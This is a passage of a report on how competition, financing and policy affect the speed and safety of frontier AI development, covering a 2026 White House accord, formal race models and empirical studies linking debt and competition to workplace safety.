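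More money was also at stake than in the Pentagon contract, which had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, which works out to roughly $2.3 billion over the 18 days when customers had no access to the new models. If those models would have added 10% to 30% to that revenue, Anthropic lost between $230 million and $680 million in sales. The loss may have been lower, because the models had been out for only three days and many customers could go back to an older one. Even so, the episode gives every developer a financial reason to show a powerful model to officials before launch, when a problem would delay the release instead of forcing a sudden withdrawal.

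### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it behaves, both during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems unintentionally.
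2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord sets no minimum testing window, no limit on how fast models may improve and no condition under which a company must stop, so a company could have all four layers in place and still launch as quickly as before. It also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves.

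Audits could slow some launches. If an outside evaluator has to examine each new model, the developer must finish it early enough to leave time for the evaluation. If the auditor instead visits once a year to check that procedures exist, the audit need not delay any launch. The accord's wording allows either arrangement. Whether audits can slow a race without a speed limit also depends on how rivals respond, which race models can explore.

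The board committee may matter less at OpenAI, which already has a safety committee that can halt a release, than at Anthropic, where it is unclear who has the final say over a release. At Anthropic, a committee that receives auditors' reports would at least ensure that directors hear about problems. The accord makes the committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed, but does not explicitly give it the power to stop a launch.

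*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Amodei signed the agreement but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions fit the text, which mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense but commits nobody to writing them.

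### Whether competition with China rules out a pause

Trump's reason for shelving the May order was a version of a common argument against slowing AI development. In this argument, an American pause would not bind Chinese competitors. If advanced AI brings a large military or economic advantage, a pause would give that advantage away and make the world less safe, even if it made American models safer. The Pentagon's strategy follows similar reasoning. Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". He names only "adversaries" in the memo, but GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the strategy as partly a response to China's military build-up.

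The argument is strong against a long pause by one country alone, because Chinese developers would go on training models and American developers could not make them stop. It is weaker against a delay of weeks or months, because a country that is ahead can delay that long without losing its whole lead. If American developers were six months ahead, one 90-day delay would leave them three months ahead. A second would use up the rest, unless Chinese developers also slowed down or the extra testing prevented a failure that would have caused an even longer delay.

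Delaying a public release also need not delay military access. Under the June order, government officials can see a covered model before anyone else outside the company, and a developer could let the military use a model before releasing it to the public. The Pentagon measures its target from the date of public release, but nothing prevents it from arranging earlier access. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against a pause in training than against a pause before release.

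A quick public release can help a competitor. Chinese developers can copy some of an American model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation), but only once they have access to it. Trump's June memorandum on national security tells agencies to help companies defend against distillation. Theft is a similar risk. Anthropic delayed training a model while it strengthened its defences, which protected whatever lead that model would have given.

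The administration accepted part of this reply when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials who wanted to preserve the American lead decided that keeping a model from foreign users served national security better than leaving it on sale, even though Americans also lost access for 18 days.

Some supporters of a slowdown answer that the United States and China should slow down together. This would remove the main objection, since neither would lose ground to the other. But each would need a way to check that the other was complying, and a government can hide a training run more easily than a public launch. An agreement to test models before release would be easier to verify than an agreement to stop training them, and it would leave both countries free to keep building stronger models.

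## Formal models of racing, financing and safety spending

Economists use race models to explore what a developer would do if its rivals slowed down or its debts doubled, which contracts and official records can't show. Most of these models contain no investors, lenders or leases. They still help in judging the effects of money because they identify what money would have to change to affect a developer's choices, chiefly the size of the winner's prize and how much a developer loses by waiting.

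### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

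A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

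s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals lower safety because a team that seldom wins has little to lose by making its own AI more dangerous, while a cut in safety improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

Knowledge of capabilities can lower safety too. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. With µ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

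| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals can make the race less dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is 10, the probability of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

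Risk also falls if enmity is lower, or if µ is larger, since skill then matters more than corner-cutting. Finance affects enmity most directly. Amazon owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it loses less than their founders do when one beats the other. But Amazon doesn't decide when either company releases a model, and the founders and employees who make that decision mostly own shares in only one of them.

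### Racing for 18 months or pacing for 69

Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses once, and the model does not include time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures the same trade-off in months and shares of compute. Three developers race from a model that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of compute, so each developer chooses only the share for capability research, which it keeps for the whole race.

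The danger at any moment is

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × exp(−S)

F is the capability of the developer's best model. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model that capable in use, and k(F) is the danger of moving up to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows every month. As S grows, exp(−S) shrinks, so a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by about 64%. The monthly hazards add up to H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

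Waiting gives safety research time to catch up, but it also means living longer with existing models. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the "value of a month". When all three developers put half their compute into capability research, this value is 8.3%, or a reduction of 0.083 in H.

A developer that arrives a month sooner gains in two ways. It gets its profits earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r. It also improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, by an amount that depends on the prize's share of everything at stake (π) and on how much a head start counts (κ). With N developers, each counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. The danger therefore has to be N times the private gain before the developer slows down, and it accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least

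N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

For three developers this comes to 8.3%, of which 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.50 from the danger each developer ignores and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. A rule that sets the same research share for every developer removes the last two parts, because nobody falls behind and the industry as a whole counts all of the danger. The threshold for accepting a month of delay then falls to 0.25%.

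| | Compute in capability research | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule almost stops capability research. Even with a 12-month limit, it is much stricter than Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days.

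### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and set κ to the value that makes them choose that share. Discounting and the ignored danger explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, and the calculation attributes the rest to the contest, so the contest's large effect follows partly from the assumed compute share. If developers hurry for some other reason, such as a founder's ambition or an investor's demands, the calculation would include that in the contest's effect.

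The share of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule that is due to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. Removing it after developers already count all the danger their own research adds closes only the remaining 39%. The average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the contest and developers' disregard for the danger they add multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds gives three times as much weight to every private gain, relative to that danger.

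The result also depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because discounting and the ignored danger would already push developers beyond 50% research. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those don't assume a race at full speed. The direction of Gan's result is therefore more reliable than its size.

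Financing can enter this model only through the prize or the discount rate. If the prize were 25% of the total stake instead of 50%, racing developers would put 8.4% of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

An increase in the discount rate has the opposite effect. Gan uses 3% a year. If developers instead used 12%, which lies between the 8.5% on Anthropic's unguaranteed chip debt and the 15% yield on CoreWeave's bonds, the hurdle for another month of delay would rise from 8.3% to 10.5%. On Gan's figures, that would push capability research above 75% of compute and the probability of catastrophe above 79%. Expensive capital could therefore make a race faster even if lenders made no demands of developers.

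Contracts for future compute reduce the time a developer loses by slowing down. In the model, each developer's compute doubles every six months whatever it decides, so one that slows down does its later research with more chips. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% stretches the 18 months to only 22.

The model ignores income from customers, so a developer in it loses nothing by serving no one. A real developer that pays for its chips out of sales has to use many of them to serve customers, which leaves fewer for research. The need to pay for chips could therefore slow its capability research while giving it a reason to release finished models.

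### One developer's restraint and the White House Accord

Gan also calculated that if one of the three developers alone slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A promise by all three to slow down would not last without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again.

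In this model, the White House Accord doesn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and so leaves each developer's gain from speeding up unchanged.

Audits could still lead developers to do more safety research. If racing developers each put 25% of their compute into safety instead of 5%, they would use all the rest for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall to 4.1% if they also followed a common rule on speed. If audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would race faster, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the improvement.

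A fall of 21 percentage points is still a large benefit for an agreement that doesn't limit speed, but Gan assumes the higher safety share instead of deriving it from the audits. Gan also doesn't model whether auditors would find problems or companies would fix them.

### When more rivals or more money make a race safer

In Gan's model, a developer keeps all its compute when it gains a rival. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead assume that the whole industry has a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely.

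There is also a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, while below it a firm can expect to gain from AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race. The firm may therefore as well try to win.

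Whether extra resources raise or lower the risk depends on the same critical market size. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also lower the risk, because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed. Beyond the critical size, they raise the risk. On this account, the effect of a large fundraising on safety depends on how many serious rivals the company has, and a limit on compute could make a small industry less safe.

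*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly identifies a "suicide region" in which competition makes firms deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. The result depends on the winner getting a very large prize and later arrivals getting little. Making the possible catastrophe worse doesn't restrain the firms, because every firm would suffer it, whoever caused it. Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to be first, and well-designed liability would make the firm that caused the harm bear more of the cost.

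In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that more competitors can make a race less reckless. In that model, players compete by raising the level of an unsafe activity, and everyone's survival is at risk if the level passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players reduces recklessness. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium, so a single developer with poor incentives could matter more than the number of developers. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper in which fragmentation raises risk. The two papers reach opposite results because they make different assumptions about the race.

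A rise in the price of compute can also increase or reduce safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute for both performance and safety. If the developers are alike, a higher price promotes safety only when performance grows faster with compute than safety does. Suppose that doubling compute raises performance by 74% and safety by 32%. A price rise that halved everyone's compute would then cut performance by 43% and safety by only 24%, so there would be less new danger for each unit of safety. If safety responded more strongly to compute than performance did, the same price rise would increase the danger for each unit of safety.

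Jensen and colleagues also studied subsidies, which are similar to cheap chips from an investor. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely. A limited subsidy usually helps if it goes to a developer that considers safety much harder to achieve than its rivals do. If the developer is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals, a subsidy often makes the race more dangerous. Anthropic's backers might therefore improve safety or worsen it, depending on how much more cautious Anthropic is than its rivals, which nobody has measured.

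### When rivals can watch each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other, and knowing more about rivals tends to raise risk. Real developers release one model after another, and each can react to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may occur that ends both firms' profits.

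A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β, where α is the larger. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. It determines how the firms can behave:

- If it is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race. Permanent pacing at the speed of safety cannot last, because either firm would earn more by racing.
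- If it is between (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α, both racing and pacing can last.
- If it is above (1 − g) × α, pacing can last but permanent racing by both firms cannot. Even against a rival that never stops racing, a leader would gain by pausing its advance for a while.

In the middle range, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would do better if both paced. But if one is slightly ahead and its rival races regardless, the leader keeps racing too, because slowing down until the rival catches up would earn it about 1.5% less.

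Faster safety progress and greater danger both favour pacing. A lower discount rate does too, if the danger keeps growing as the firms get further ahead of safety, so investors who want quick returns would make pacing harder to sustain. Greater danger favours restraint in this model but not in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, largely because firms that can observe and respond to each other can gain by slowing down.

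Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that breaks the pace can build a lead before its rival responds. At some intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough.

Holding models back for longer tests could make mutual restraint less stable, because rivals would go longer without seeing them. Developers could avoid this by telling an evaluator or each other what their internal models can do.

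Gan finds that complete openness would have a larger effect. If all developers published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### Debt and the timing of releases

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) presents a model in which debt directly affects release timing. A company chooses when to make cheap, easily reversible updates ("patches") and when to make expensive, hard-to-reverse changes ("pivots"), such as switching to a new base model. It also chooses how often to publish information about performance and safety, and buyers adopt its product once they think well enough of it.

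Buhai compares the company's total value with and without debt. Debt can distort decisions because a company's owners don't bear all the losses if it fails. But lenders who take over a failed company can pay to reverse a bad decision, so the value that debt destroys can't be greater than the cost of reversing it. A patch costs almost nothing to reverse, so debt doesn't change when the company releases it. Debt can distort the timing of a pivot, but the loss is still limited to the cost of reversing the pivot.

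If new owners would have to spend $400 million to reverse a switch to a new base model, for example, a switch badly timed because of debt could destroy at most $400 million of the company's value. The bound limits the lost value but doesn't show whether the switch would come too early or too late, or by how many days. It also covers only losses to the company's owners and lenders, so a release that harmed the public could stay well within it.

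The result depends on how easily a new owner could reverse a release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the bound would be much looser for such models. Buhai suggests testing the theory with companies' release notes and evaluation reports. If the theory is right, heavily indebted developers should issue patches when other developers do and differ only in their major releases. Published performance and safety information should also become scarcer just before a major release, whether or not the company has debt.

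### Buyers who pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines when customers would pay for a safer model. In the paper's setup, one developer sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, and the developer pays nothing. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over the price. The agencies can pay for more training of their own before they compete for customers.

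Competition can raise safety spending because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take sales from its rivals. Each agency counts those sales as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. With five agencies, moderately similar services and accident costs that halve when safety data doubles, the formulas imply that each agency would aim for 53% more safety data than the amount that maximises combined profit.

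Adding agencies does not always raise spending, because more competition also lowers each agency's sales and profits, giving it less reason to invest.

The developer may spend too little on safety training because the training benefits every agency, but the developer has to bargain for a share of the gain and never gets all of it. It spends more under a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed. Most of Anthropic's business customers pay by usage, which leads to less safety spending in this formal model, though its newer contracts with a minimum spend are somewhat closer to subscriptions.

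Tsoy's result depends on buyers suffering from accidents. If the harm falls on outsiders, buyers have no reason to pay to prevent it unless a regulator fines them. A minimum safety standard can raise investment, but a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and includes only one developer in the main model. The theory therefore suggests that customers can push a developer to reduce everyday errors, but it doesn't show that this pressure would persist if developers were racing.

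A government that bears the losses from a model's failures has the same reason to pay for safety as the travel agencies. The Pentagon's 30-day target rewards quick delivery instead.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

Developers also spend money on finding dangers and warning others about them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows how a warning can speed up the race. Suppose that Alder, one of the hypothetical developers from earlier, finds proof that its model has a dangerous ability. Alder can warn the people who would defend against that ability, but its rival Birch will hear the warning too. Advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so Birch learns that Alder may be ahead, and Birch may speed up to catch it.

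In Ding's numerical example, 70% of developers with such a finding are advanced, and Birch speeds up if it thinks the chance that a developer is advanced is at least 60%. Being chased harms an advanced developer three times as much as a less advanced one, so advanced developers stay silent more often. Their silence makes a warning weaker evidence of progress, and Birch reacts to only some warnings. The outcome depends on the private return to warning, which combines the developer's benefit from preventing accidents with any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity.

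| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that warn | 18% | 33% |
| Less advanced developers that warn | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the probability of an accident | Down 0.024 points | Up 0.077 points |

Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely. Alder would suffer from the accident too, so it warns only if the protection outweighs the danger from a faster Birch. An outside reward can lead Alder to warn even when the danger outweighs the protection. A small reward can still help, because some developers would otherwise stay silent. In this example, the risk is lowest at a return of about 2.5. Investors who valued a reputation for caution could supply such a reward, but they could also make it too large.

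In the case with a return of 4, adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the chance that a public warning triggers a chase from 61% to 8%, and makes the fall in accident risk more than six times as large. Early government access to models might provide such a channel if rivals don't learn what officials found. A warning also wouldn't trigger a chase if danger revealed little about progress. If Birch thought it could never catch up, the news would discourage it.

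There is little evidence of the effect so far. In April 2026 Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of its unreleased Mythos Preview model, and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for cyber defenders. Ding notes that public records can't establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI reported that it began work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That suggests developers react quickly to news of a rival's progress, though the rumours were not a safety warning.

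### Which channels raise the prize and which raise the cost of waiting

None of these models covers every kind of financing. Applied to the deals that developers have actually made, they suggest the following effects:

| Arrangement | Prize for being first | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A share price that depends on having the leading model | Higher | Higher if staff or funding depend on the price |
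| A large cash reserve | No direct effect | Lower |
| A payment that depends on a launch by a set date | No direct effect | Higher until the date |
| Fixed payments for compute that is in use | No direct effect | No effect while the developer can pay |
| Prepaid compute that would otherwise sit idle | No direct effect | Higher |
| Debt | No direct effect | Higher if interest rates rise or default is near |
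| A government preference for the newest model | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |
| The White House Accord | No effect | No effect |

Of these arrangements, only equity clearly makes the prize much larger, because shareholders keep the extra profits if the company wins. Equity can also lower the cost of waiting if the company raises more than it needs. The payment that depends on a launch date is hypothetical, since no published deal includes one.

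Fixed payments give a developer more reason to release a model sooner only if it might run out of cash before release. The same contract could therefore lead a company with little cash to release sooner but have no effect on a rich one.

Some arrangements slow a race by making each developer bear more of the danger it creates, without changing the prize or what it loses by waiting. Liability would do this, and so does the threat of export controls like those that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. In Gan's model, if each of the three developers counted all of the danger its own research adds, they would cut capability research from 50% of compute to 3.1%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, with the prize unchanged.

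## Experiments and natural experiments outside the AI laboratories

Race models predict how developers would respond if their rivals, debts or prizes changed, but nobody can test this by changing those things for a randomly chosen half of the frontier developers. Researchers have instead paid volunteers to take part in a simulated AI race, and studied industries with thousands of firms, where a tax change or a credit crisis altered the finances of some firms but not others. The industry studies provide fairly good evidence that a shortage of money makes workplaces more dangerous, while the simulated race provides much weaker evidence about competition.

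### A simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them. Each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round whatever the rival did: 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted about nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

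Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% chance of a setback.

These rules give the following expected earnings, in points, over nine rounds:

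| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Choosing Unsafe once against a cautious rival is very profitable at every level of risk, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize.

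Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their attitude to risk made no clear difference.

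The researchers added the 10% group after players had not behaved as the model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in how often they chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant.

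The paper's main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not predicted. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The type of regression the researchers had preregistered gives an odds ratio of only about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

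Even the larger ratio doesn't show that players were reacting to their rivals. If one player always prefers Unsafe and her rival copies her, his last move will predict her next one even though she is ignoring him. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these results as the causal effect of one round on the next.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant, and is not significant if the regression omits the player's first move. But for a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

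The experiment also cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and the same prize to win. Some might have chosen Unsafe even when developing alone, since it paid more in every round. To test the effect of competition, researchers could randomly give some players no rival, or vary how much of the prize goes to the winner. They could also replace the rival with a computer that plays randomly chosen moves, which would show whether people respond to a rival's unsafe play.

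### Scientists who fear being beaten

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which scores each structure on objective measures of quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to study what happens when several teams might be working on the same protein. They predicted each structure's citations from features that scientists could see before starting work, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

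Teams were over 60% more likely to race each other on the promising structures. Scientists also finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference.

Promising proteins might be harder to solve well, so Hill and Stein used a comparison group of publicly funded consortia, whose mission was to map many proteins and which published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If difficulty explained the whole gap in quality, the consortia's promising structures should have been worse by just as much, but they were worse by less. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining 0.4 standard deviations, and a reduction of more than four months in working time, to competition.

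The consortia also deposited their structures about a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper, yet their work on promising proteins was more careful. An early release date is weak evidence of rushed work if the team saved time by skipping a step that doesn't improve quality.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that another team was either very unlikely or very likely to be working on something similar. Scientists expected to finish the work in 17 months if a rival was unlikely and 11 months if one was likely. Those told a rival was likely also planned fewer quality checks, but an index of these checks was only 3.4% lower. Other fields of science showed similar patterns.

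These are stated intentions from the roughly one in ten biologists who replied, so real behaviour could differ. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the type of project explains the difference. The figures also suggest that scientists under pressure save most of their time in ways other than skipping whole checks. They might work longer hours, put other projects aside or do each check less thoroughly, and only the last reduces quality.

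The race among scientists to publish a protein structure first most resembles the effect of equity, which makes being first more valuable to an AI developer. But protein scientists usually can't see how far their rivals have got, while AI developers see each other's releases. A developer that loses one launch can also win the next, whereas each structure can be published first only once.

### Debt, cash and injuries at work

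Factories provide better evidence on debt, because US employers must keep records of injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched these records to the accounts of 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6% higher the next year. Injuries rose after debt did, not before, so it is less likely that accidents caused the borrowing. Some other change at the company could still have caused both.

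Cohn and Wardlaw therefore also studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared those companies' workplaces with similar workplaces elsewhere. The estimates below are for a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits, which gained cash | Down 8.7% | The size of the cash gain is an estimate |
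| The 2007–2008 credit crisis | Those with a lot of debt due within a year, which lost cash | Up 11.9% | Injury rates were already moving differently in the two groups |
| Changes in the oil price, 2002–2009 | Oil companies, at their workplaces outside oil production | Down 8.4% when cash flow rose | Only 150 workplaces at 19 companies |

The observed changes after the tax break and the credit crisis were smaller, between 2% and 3%. Cohn and Wardlaw scaled them up because the events changed cash flow by much less than 15% of assets. But all three results are in the same direction, and no single weakness explains all of them. Extra cash also had a stronger effect at companies with more debt.

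Safety spending may be vulnerable because its costs are immediate, while its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Safety managers told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets were an important obstacle. AI developers face a similar problem, since a month of testing that finds nothing may have been unnecessary or missed something.

Debt can affect a company's customers as well as its employees. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more severe recalls. The study used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries to help separate cause from correlation. A product recall is closer to a faulty AI model than a factory injury is, but recalls depend partly on whether anyone finds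 the fault, so a company that looked harder for faults could have more recalls even if its products were safer.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), the study closest to the case of private credit, examines companies that broke a loan covenant. A breach lets lenders press the borrower to cut costs, and this pressure made work more dangerous for ordinary employees. These results suggest that lenders can reduce safety when they are trying to get their money back, even though they have reasons to want more care. Companies that break covenants are often already in trouble, however, so the lenders' influence is hard to isolate.

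The effect of debt on safety may be small until a company is close to failing. Cohn and Wardlaw review research on airlines that linked debt to accidents only at carriers whose debts exceeded their assets. They also cite a small study in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. They suggest that companies can cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule. Debt might also make some managers more careful, because a wasteful company with large repayments won't survive.

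A developer that is short of cash and has rent due therefore resembles these companies much more closely than Anthropic does after its listing. CoreWeave resembles them financially, but it doesn't decide how long to test a model.

### When sales are growing fast

Most frontier developers are growing quickly, which creates its own pressure on safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examined how changes in world metal prices affected safety at American mines. A higher price gives a mine more cash to spend on safety, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive.

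The second effect was stronger. When prices rose, injury rates increased substantially and mines broke more safety rules. When mines gained cash without any change in the value of their output, injuries fell. This difference matters for AI because a share sale and a surge in customers both give a developer more cash, but only the surge makes it more expensive to hold back a model.

On this evidence, the cash from Anthropic's listing should make it easier for the company to pay for testing, while its fast-growing revenue makes a delayed launch cost more.

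If a new model would add 20% to a developer's revenue, a month's delay costs $400 million in sales when revenue is $2 billion a month, and $1.2 billion when it is $6 billion. At the higher revenue, the developer can afford the delay more easily, but its managers have three times as much to gain by ending the tests early.

A mine can produce more only by working its people and machines harder, and tired workers have more accidents. A developer that has finished testing a model can release it without making its testers work harder, so the comparison with mining fits better when safety staff must test several models at once because customers want all of them.

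### Quarterly targets and outside analysts

Publicly traded companies face another pressure, because analysts forecast their profits and investors notice when profits fall short. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found more injuries at companies that met or just beat these forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider, a workplace-safety publication. That is a 12.5% higher injury rate.

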